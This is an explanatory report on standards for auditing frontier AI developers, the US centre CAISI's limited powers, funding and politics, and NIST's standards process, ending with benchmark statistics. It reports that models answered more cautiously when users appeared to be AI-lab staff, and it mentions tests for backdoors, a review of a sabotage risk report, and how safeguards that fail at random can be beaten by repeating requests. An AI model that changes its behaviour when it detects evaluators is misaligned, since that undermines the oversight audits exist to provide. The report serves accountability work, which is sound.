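# Auditing standards for frontier AI and the role of government centres such as CAISI

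## What is an audit of a frontier AI developer, and what would a standard for it say?

An audit of a frontier AI developer is an outsider's check of the company's claims about safety and security, and of the systems and practices behind those claims. The auditor works against criteria set in advance and sees information that the public does not. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Comparable checks are routine in other industries. Accountants examine listed companies' books, for example, and laboratories test children's products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that audits of frontier AI in the full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, although a growing number of looser outside assessments did. Several of the 48 authors, who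 argue for more auditing, work for organisations that would do it. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

Four government bodies already do part of this work or write guidance for it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US measurement and standards agency. By law, it also coordinates standards and conformity checks across federal, state and local government, according to NIST's *Conformity assessment*. CAISI is the centre within NIST that tests frontier models. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, where "super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier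 models. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its director designates certain models under Executive Order 14409 because of their cyber capabilities.

### Why public information falls short

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports on the model's behaviour and risks, and anyone with an account can question the model directly. Brundage and colleagues argue that this is seldom enough to establish whether a safety claim is true. Published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to judge whether the result carries over to real use, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad findings. A company may also run its riskiest model only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer guardrails, and outsiders testing the public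 product would examine neither.

There is also some evidence that models answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and varied the identity the user presented. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A tester whom the model recognises as an expert may therefore get slightly different answers from the public.

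Some of the missing detail should stay unpublished because it is a trade secret or dangerous. Developers already withhold details of how a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Evaluators also keep some information secret. According to UK AISI's summary, a paper by its Canadian counterpart recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding hazardous datasets and techniques for getting round safeguards. One reason is to prevent misuse. Another is that leaked test questions can end up in a model's training data and spoil the test.

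An auditor sees a developer's confidential material and publishes a conclusion that people without that access can use. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who grant such access today mostly do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms few outsiders see, and that these developers can influence the timing, the scope and what is published afterwards.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

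The usual vocabulary for outside checks comes from product safety. Its reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, explains the ideas using everyday goods such as an electric coffee pot.

Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure, as when a laboratory measures whether an electric pot leaks current. At this stage, nobody has vouched for the pot. The AI counterpart is an *evaluation*, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluation might count how many of fifty hacking exercises a model completes.

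An *audit* goes further. ISO/IEC define it as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing meets specified requirements, which must be defined beforehand. An auditor of the coffee pot's maker might read production records and ask what happened to the batch that failed. At an AI developer, the auditor might examine test reports, records of safety decisions and security arrangements, with an evaluation as one piece of evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor verify particular claims, such as that a training run used the stated amount of computing power, and judge the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

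They insist on looking at the whole company because an auditor who assesses one component correctly can still misjudge the risk. Carnahan and Phelps similarly argue that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot give confidence that the pot is electrically safe. Even a careful evaluation of an AI model gives an outsider little evidence about whether thieves could copy it or whether staff can overrule a failed test.

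*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that the object meets the requirements. It is meant to give assurance, but ISO/IEC caution that it carries no legal guarantee of its own. *Accreditation* is a formal statement by a higher body that a laboratory, certifier or auditor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

The vocabulary also sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the maker, or someone under its control, examines its own product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a buyer. A third-party check is done by a person or organisation that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who acts on the company's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check, so hiring an outside firm does not by itself make a check third-party. ISO/IEC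 also count regulators and central government purchasers as second parties, whereas people who write about AI, including Brundage and colleagues, generally count tests by CAISI and UK AISI as third-party.

"Third-party assessment" is a looser term than audit. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, uses it for outside work that may confirm a safety claim, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 could query a model and read its answers but not look inside it. A company can therefore truthfully report a third-party assessment without having been audited.

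### Four things a standard can fix

In the definition Carnahan and Phelps quote, a standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A standard for audits of frontier AI developers could specify how to measure, what result is good enough, how the company must manage risk, and how the auditor must work.

How to measure a model's abilities has received a good deal of attention. One recent text is *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a NIST document called AI 800-2. Under this guidance, evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they mean to measure. They should then pick a test that captures that ability,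 and check that it is hard enough to separate strong models and unlikely to have leaked into training data. Because a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is, they should also work to draw out what the model can really do, which is called elicitation. If software grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

However, the guide covers automatically graded tests, largely of capability, and leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Some people doubt outside assessments altogether. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has called them "pseudoscience", as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Guidance of this kind is a partial answer to his criticism, but only if evaluators follow it.

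**What result is good enough** is the least developed of the four. Carnahan and Phelps describe a performance standard for a water pipe, which states the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. Frontier AI has some test methods but hardly any required results. The Network's guide excludes the interpretation of results. Brundage and colleagues found few substantive requirements in existing regulation, which generally obliges a developer to have some kind of safety policy, and no audit criteria that were both widely accepted and detailed enough to use. An auditor must therefore rely largely on thresholds that the developer set for itself. Such an audit can establish whether the developer met its thresholds, but not whether they were adequate.

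One argument against fixed requirements is that once a test score becomes a pass mark, companies have a reason to improve the score rather than the safety it is meant to measure. Another is that standards tend to change over years and models over months. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. But this second problem mostly affects rules about design, and a stated limit on tolerable risk would go out of date more slowly. The harder problem is probably connecting a test score to the chance of real-world harm, which is necessary for deciding what score corresponds to that limit.

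A standard would set out how a company must manage risk. Other fields have mature models for this, such as ISO 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security. A certifier checks both the company's written policies and whether it follows them. Frontier developers mostly write their own policies. Brundage and colleagues compared those policies with the risks they want audits to cover, and found that the policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as emotional dependence.

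A standard would say how the auditor must work. ISO and IEC have general rules for testing laboratories and for bodies that audit management systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard for AI called AEF-1. It covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what they could and could not examine, any limits on publication, and conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues also propose that every report state an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves.

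### From standards body to developer

In product safety, these texts and organisations form a chain. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires workplace products to meet safety requirements and relies on private laboratories to check that they do. OSHA decides which laboratories qualify and continues to audit them. It calls this "recognition", but it acts as an accreditation body.

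| Place in the chain | A coffee pot for an American workplace | A frontier model, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO and IEC write the rules for laboratories and certifiers | Partly filled: guidance on testing and on evaluators' conduct, no accepted set of audit criteria |
| Accreditation body | OSHA recognises laboratories | Empty |
| Auditor | A recognised private laboratory | Partly filled: specialist evaluators, none accredited for this work |
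| Company under audit | The manufacturer | Filled: the developers |

NIST is trying to fill part of the top row. In an outline for an AI testing standard, it proposes to write a first draft and pass it to the international process, where NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor. The draft would offer a framework for designing tests but would not prescribe particular methods, because those are changing too fast.

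Brundage and colleagues propose filling the empty row with an accreditation programme for auditors and an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. Neither has to be an ordinary government agency. ISO/IEC allow an accreditation body to get its authority from the state, contracts or market acceptance.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, is the closest existing example of a frontier AI auditor. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies that signed the Accord, a White House pledge, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. However, no accreditation body exists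 to tell them which auditors are qualified.

### Voluntary standards and legal duties

A standard does not bind anyone by itself. A company may adopt one because customers ask for it, or because it wants evidence of reasonable care in case someone sues. A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees to it, and usually carries a penalty. American rules on children's products, for instance, combine compulsory third-party testing with recalls and civil and criminal penalties.

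A law can turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement by referring to it. ISO and IEC have no power over an American laboratory, but OSHA makes compliance with two of their standards, ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17065, a condition of recognition. This approach appeals to governments because officials can set the aim and leave specialists to maintain the technical detail. Guidance from the White House budget office tells US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their conformity checks. A purchaser can also require compliance through a contract, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments demand audits before they buy AI for health care or defence.

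The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review points out that it creates no legal requirement, no penalties and no supervising agency. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names no single testing method, and it leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves. Writing its terms into law would make them compulsory but would not provide the missing testing method or standards. If a statute requires an audit before a standard exists, and sets no criteria of its own, the auditor and the company will have to decide between them what the audit covers and what counts as passing.

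## What is CAISI, and what can it make a developer do?

CAISI is the US government's main office for testing frontier models, but it cannot make a developer do anything. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements. A company may refuse to let the centre test a model, or may allow the tests and then release the model whatever they find, disregarding any advice. CAISI's findings affect a release only if the company, or officials with legal powers of their own, act on them.

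### From safety institute to "super intelligence" centre

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Cooperation was voluntary from the start. Leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, the Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

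Donald Trump's return to office in 2025 made the institute's future uncertain, and it took no part in an AI summit in Paris early that year. In May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that officials planned to rename it. One of Axios's two unnamed sources had seen a draft press release, which said the institute would keep largely the same responsibilities.

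On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). A week earlier, he had told an awards ceremony that people wanted a place to ask whether a model was safe, and had added "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

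Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The testing itself seems to have carried on much as before, to judge by two unnamed sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But the Commerce Department's list of tasks also includes a good deal besides looking for danger. CAISI is to:

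- act as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems;
- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
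- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition, and look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- develop test methods, and carry out tests, with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

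Nothing in the list covers the social harms that Brundage and colleagues want audits to include.

The latest renaming changed much less. In autumn 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents, as ExecutiveGov reports, and the centre took its present name. NIST's web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks in nearly the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

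### No legal power over a developer

CAISI's tasks come from an announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Congress has not written them into law, and such an announcement cannot create duties for private companies. Transformer concludes that nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to the centre. A later secretary could also change the tasks as easily as Lutnick did.

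Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, provides for voluntary early access to certain models but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, clearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a basis in law but no "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority".

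The Associated Press compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. CAISI runs tests, but it has no power to set binding standards.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That summer, the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but Transformer describes its role in both decisions as peripheral.

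In the Anthropic case, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Chris Fall, then the centre's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. According to Transformer, however, the outcome came from a struggle among people who had influence with the president. They included former AI czar David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

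This account relies partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and Transformer is tentative about how little the test results counted. Transformer's writers are also hardly neutral about whether the government should test more, because their main funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for a lot of AI safety work. But some of the evidence is public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on these models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, and they give no sign that CAISI's tests changed anything. CAISI may still have found vulnerabilities, because the companies wrote the reports and the centre could have given its results to officials privately.

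The government restricted a model using export controls, which limit who may receive a technology from the United States. Officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department have the power to impose these controls. A worrying CAISI result could in principle lead them to do so again, so developers have some reason to care about the centre's findings, as long as they think those officials will pay attention.

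### Money and staff

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ depending on whether they include a federal loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the Associated Press also gives $10 million a year. Transformer gives about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan that CAISI receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' technology projects.

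Congress provides $10 million, but the centre has roughly $15 million available in 2026. The higher amount will not last, because the loan runs out and CAISI will presumably have to repay it. *Full Committee Markup*, the House Science Committee's record of its June session, lists an amendment on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans that Representative Zoe Lofgren offered and then withdrew.

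Comparisons with UK AISI vary for the same reason. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. With CAISI's funding at $15 million and $10 million respectively, these ratios imply similar British budgets of about $90 million and $80 million. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Transformer's figures imply that UK AISI has more money per employee, though less than twice as much.

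CAISI lacks people and money more than skill. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are reputed to be among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, previously led work at OpenAI on alignment, or getting models to behave as their makers intend. A small expert team can test a few models well, but it would struggle to examine every important release from several companies, keep up with Chinese models and write guidance at the same time.

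### Directors, publications and a new reporting line

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer reports that unnamed people attributed the move partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to *Who is Arvind Raman?* (Financial Express). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an unnamed department official who said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary.

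Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found the post still vacant on 8 November.

The centre also became less open. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and did not explain why. Transformer, which cites no source for the claim, reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June. The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had ceased.

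The halt was less complete than these reports suggest. In late November, the centre's web page still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so CAISI must have published the assessment in the second half of June or later. The halt may have begun after the assessment came out, or it may cover only American models. The centre has also continued to publish guidance. In October, it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for handling incidents in which AI agents break the rules set for them. The centre does seem to have stopped publishing information about how particular American models performed.

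On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information, in which an unnamed White House official said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An unnamed senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

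The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it is, and both rely on anonymous sources.

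The reported arrangement may already be out of date. Cairncross lost his post as national cyber director in November, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is acting in the role until the Senate confirms a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that coordinates AI policy. If the reporting line to the national cyber director still exists, some of the government's civilian model testers now report to the director of national intelligence.

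### Closeness or independence

The White House official quoted by The Information said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House AI policymaking. The summer's events give some support to that argument, because the people who settled the Anthropic dispute were mostly outside the Commerce Department and the testers had little influence on them. Staff who report to the White House might at least be present when such decisions are made. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

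Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI cannot regulate companies directly either, but Transformer judges it more influential across its government than CAISI is across the US government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

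Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that model safety is increasingly treated as a national security matter. He thinks this favours secrecy and executive discretion, and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He argued that officials should explain such decisions in public.

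These concerns matter particularly for audits, because people without access to a model have to trust the tester. If CAISI reported a serious flaw in an Anthropic model, readers would want to know that the administration's quarrel with Anthropic hadn't influenced the finding. They would also want to know that a clean result for a company the president liked didn't reflect favouritism. Without published methods and results, they have little evidence to judge by.

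Keeping CAISI inside NIST has not provided that confidence. The White House removed Burns in April and, if Transformer is right, the administration stopped the assessments in June, months before the reported plan to move staff. Legal protection for the director and a duty to publish would probably do more for the centre's independence than its position within government. The centre could have both and still have regular access to the White House. UK AISI, for example, is close to ministers, and its findings still appear in developers' published reports.

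### What Congress could change

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) in the U.S. House on 18 June 2026, with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The bill would establish the centre by law within NIST, under the name Center for AI Security and Innovation. A draft dated 16 June sets out the bill's main terms.

The centre's director would join any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The centre could run both classified and unclassified evaluations, and could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on appointments and pay.

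Developers would still decide whether to take part. Information they supplied would stay confidential unless they agreed to release it, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate their related activities. These protections might persuade companies to share more by reducing their legal risk. But a regulator also could not use what a company had told CAISI about a dangerous flaw as grounds for ordering that company to fix it.

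The draft does less to protect the centre's independence. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's head, would choose the director, and the draft sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The centre would not have to publish its evaluations. The law would expire after five years. A future administration would find it harder to abolish the centre, but could still replace its director or keep its findings private.

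The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. Members added work on standards for AI agents, methods for explaining how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on technical experts. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

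Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". With $100 million, it would have more than the British budget implied by the published ratios. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Developers may prefer a well-funded tester with no powers to a regulator, but they would also benefit from a tester with enough staff to finish testing before a planned release.

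Other proposals would take CAISI out of NIST. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader package by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make it a separate part of the Commerce Department and have it license auditors. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with finding fault in a successful American product. The Department of Energy already has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The AI Security and Innovation Act would only allow, not require, the Commerce Secretary to study moving CAISI elsewhere within the department.

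None of this had become law by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte said that lawmakers might combine the committee's AI bills with others for a vote in December, but none had yet reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democratic control need not hurt CAISI's chances, since Democrats on the committee also supported the bill.

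If Congress makes testing compulsory, it may give the job to an agency other than CAISI. On 10 November, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and would generally let them deploy those models only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

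## How does NIST turn testing practice into standards?

NIST tests AI systems, writes up good practice as guidance, revises the guidance after public comment, and passes some of it to the private organisations that publish standards. The guidance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. By early December 2026, NIST had finished a general framework for managing AI risk and a report on the statistics of test results. Most of its guidance on testing frontier models was still in draft, and none of it set out what a full audit must cover.

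### From research to a standard

NIST starts with measurement research. NIST and CAISI staff test models, compare ways of analysing the results and look for cases where scores are misleading. CAISI's draft guidance on automated tests, for instance, draws on its experience evaluating frontier models with American developers, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

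NIST then holds workshops or publishes a request for comment to learn what outsiders know. In 2025, CAISI held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed the literature. NIST (2026) published the resulting survey of current practices and unsolved problems in March. The survey includes repeated calls for more guidance.

NIST then publishes a draft for public comment. Readers had 60 days to comment on the draft about automated tests. They have 90 days for the newest one, which CAISI released on 24 November and announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. NIST may write more than one draft before the final version.

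For most guidance, NIST's part ends there. An international standard also needs agreement among the members of a standards organisation. Since March 2025, NIST has been trying to shorten that stage by writing "zero drafts", proposals thorough enough for a committee to use as a starting point. NIST picks a topic with enough research behind it, publishes an outline, collects comments and revises the text until it is ready to submit. It also hopes to hear from people who rarely sit on standards committees, such as researchers and those affected by AI systems.

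*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) describes the last steps for the first zero draft. NIST will send the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. INCITS/AI must decide whether to propose the text, and SC 42 must decide whether to accept it as a project. If SC 42 accepts it, its members can still rewrite it.

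### How voluntary guidance comes to bind

The first zero draft uses the word "shall" only to define conformity, as Amironesei and Dunietz explain. A company's claim that its documentation conforms is true only if the documentation meets every "shall". A company that makes no such claim has no obligations under the draft. An auditor could therefore find a claim of conformity false, but could not fault a company for ignoring the draft.

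In cybersecurity, buyers have made similar documents mandatory. Federal contractors must implement SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* says NIST's draft on securing AI data centres may become a contract requirement in the same way.

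Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* shows in more detail how this works in defence. NIST wrote SP 800-172, a set of controls for protecting sensitive unclassified information against hackers who work for states, and publishes a companion document with procedures for assessing each control. The Department of War then made 24 of those controls a condition of its highest level of supplier certification. A government assessment centre checks whether suppliers meet them and can refuse certification. Frontier AI has no comparable combination of written requirements, assessment procedures and an assessor with that authority.

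The same example also shows that rules can lag behind the standards they cite. On 13 May 2026, NIST finalised a revision of SP 800-172 with 80 new controls. Suppliers seeking the certification still have to meet the February 2021 version, because the department must change its own rules before the revision applies.

Legislatures can avoid this delay by citing whatever version is newest. Texas did so in its 2025 AI law, which as enacted gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI. But this lets a federal agency change the terms of the defence without a vote in Texas.

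CAISI also has a more direct link to procurement. NIST reports that CAISI has signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations of AI systems that agencies obtain through the USAi platform.

### The documents an auditor could use

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | Final since January 2023 |
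| AI 800-1 | Managing deliberate misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025; apparently never finalised |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft, January 2026; apparently not yet final |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark results | Final report, February 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | First draft; comments until 22 February 2027 |
| AI 300-1, a zero draft | Public documentation of models and datasets | First draft, July 2026; comments closed in September |
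| Zero draft on testing and evaluation | A framework for designing tests | Outline, 2025; no full draft by the end of July 2026 |

The **AI Risk Management Framework** divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation should assign responsibility for risk, work out whom a system might harm, test it, and act on the results. NIST wants independent assessors, or staff who did not build the system, to take part in regular assessments. A 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* describes the supplement's suggestions, which include procedures for switching a system off when necessary. The guidance applies equally to a hiring tool and a frontier model, and NIST sets no limit on acceptable risk, so an auditor could use the framework only to check that a company has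 a process for managing risk.

**AI 800-1** is closer to what a frontier audit needs. NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft, and measure and control the risk before release. Developers should then watch for misuse and publish what they find. The US AI Safety Institute issued the second draft in the last days of the Biden administration and took comments until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). The list of CAISI's updates to spring 2026 includes no final version. An auditor could borrow from the draft, but a developer could fairly object that NIST never adopted it.

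**AI 800-2** covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can grade. CAISI wrote it for technical staff at developers, at companies that use AI, and at outside evaluators. It explains how to choose and run a benchmark, and how to analyse and report the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that for agents, which use tools and work through many steps, the draft also covers the software around the model, limits on tokens, time and cost, and rules for stopping a run. The International Network's guide, available as Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), refers readers to AI 800-2 for advice on agents, so the draft is influencing practice before NIST has finished it.

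Some commenters wanted the draft to cover more. The Box Commons asked CAISI to address tests that certifiers, regulators and insurers would rely on. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how reliably an agent performs as well as its average accuracy.

**AI 800-3** supplies some of the statistical methods for that. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two possible meanings of a benchmark score. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to establish because the test includes only a sample of those questions. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized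 accuracy.

NIST also tried a generalized linear mixed model, a method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It often gives narrower margins of error than a simple average, but it rests on more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On one benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a set of logic problems, but their answers to the same question varied more from run to run on the logic problems. This difference matters when auditing a safeguard. If a safeguard blocks 83% of dangerous requests and always fails on the same ones, the developer can find and fix the gaps, but if it fails at random, an attacker may only need to repeat a request.

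One of the two zero drafts, by Amironesei and Dunietz, provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public, with fields that a conforming document must fill in. An auditor could check a company's paperwork against it line by line, which is unusual for a NIST document on AI. But the draft defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, and leaves out the filters that developers put around it. NIST judges that documenting whole systems is a less mature practice. A company could therefore conform fully and still disclose little about its main safeguards. The other zero draft, the testing framework, would leave organisations to fill in their own requirements and objectives.

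NIST is also revising its vocabulary for attacks on AI systems and defences against them, so that later standards can use the same terms. Its new draft, released on 9 November, focuses on agents (NIST, 2026).

### Why ten runs are too few

Suppose an auditor runs a developer's old and new models 10 times each on a hacking exercise to see whether the new one is better. If the old model succeeds 3 times and the new one 6 times, the success rate seems to have doubled.

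But another ten runs of each model would probably give different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain each rate is. It comes from a procedure that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96. For the old model the interval is about 11% to 60%, and for the new one about 31% to 83%.

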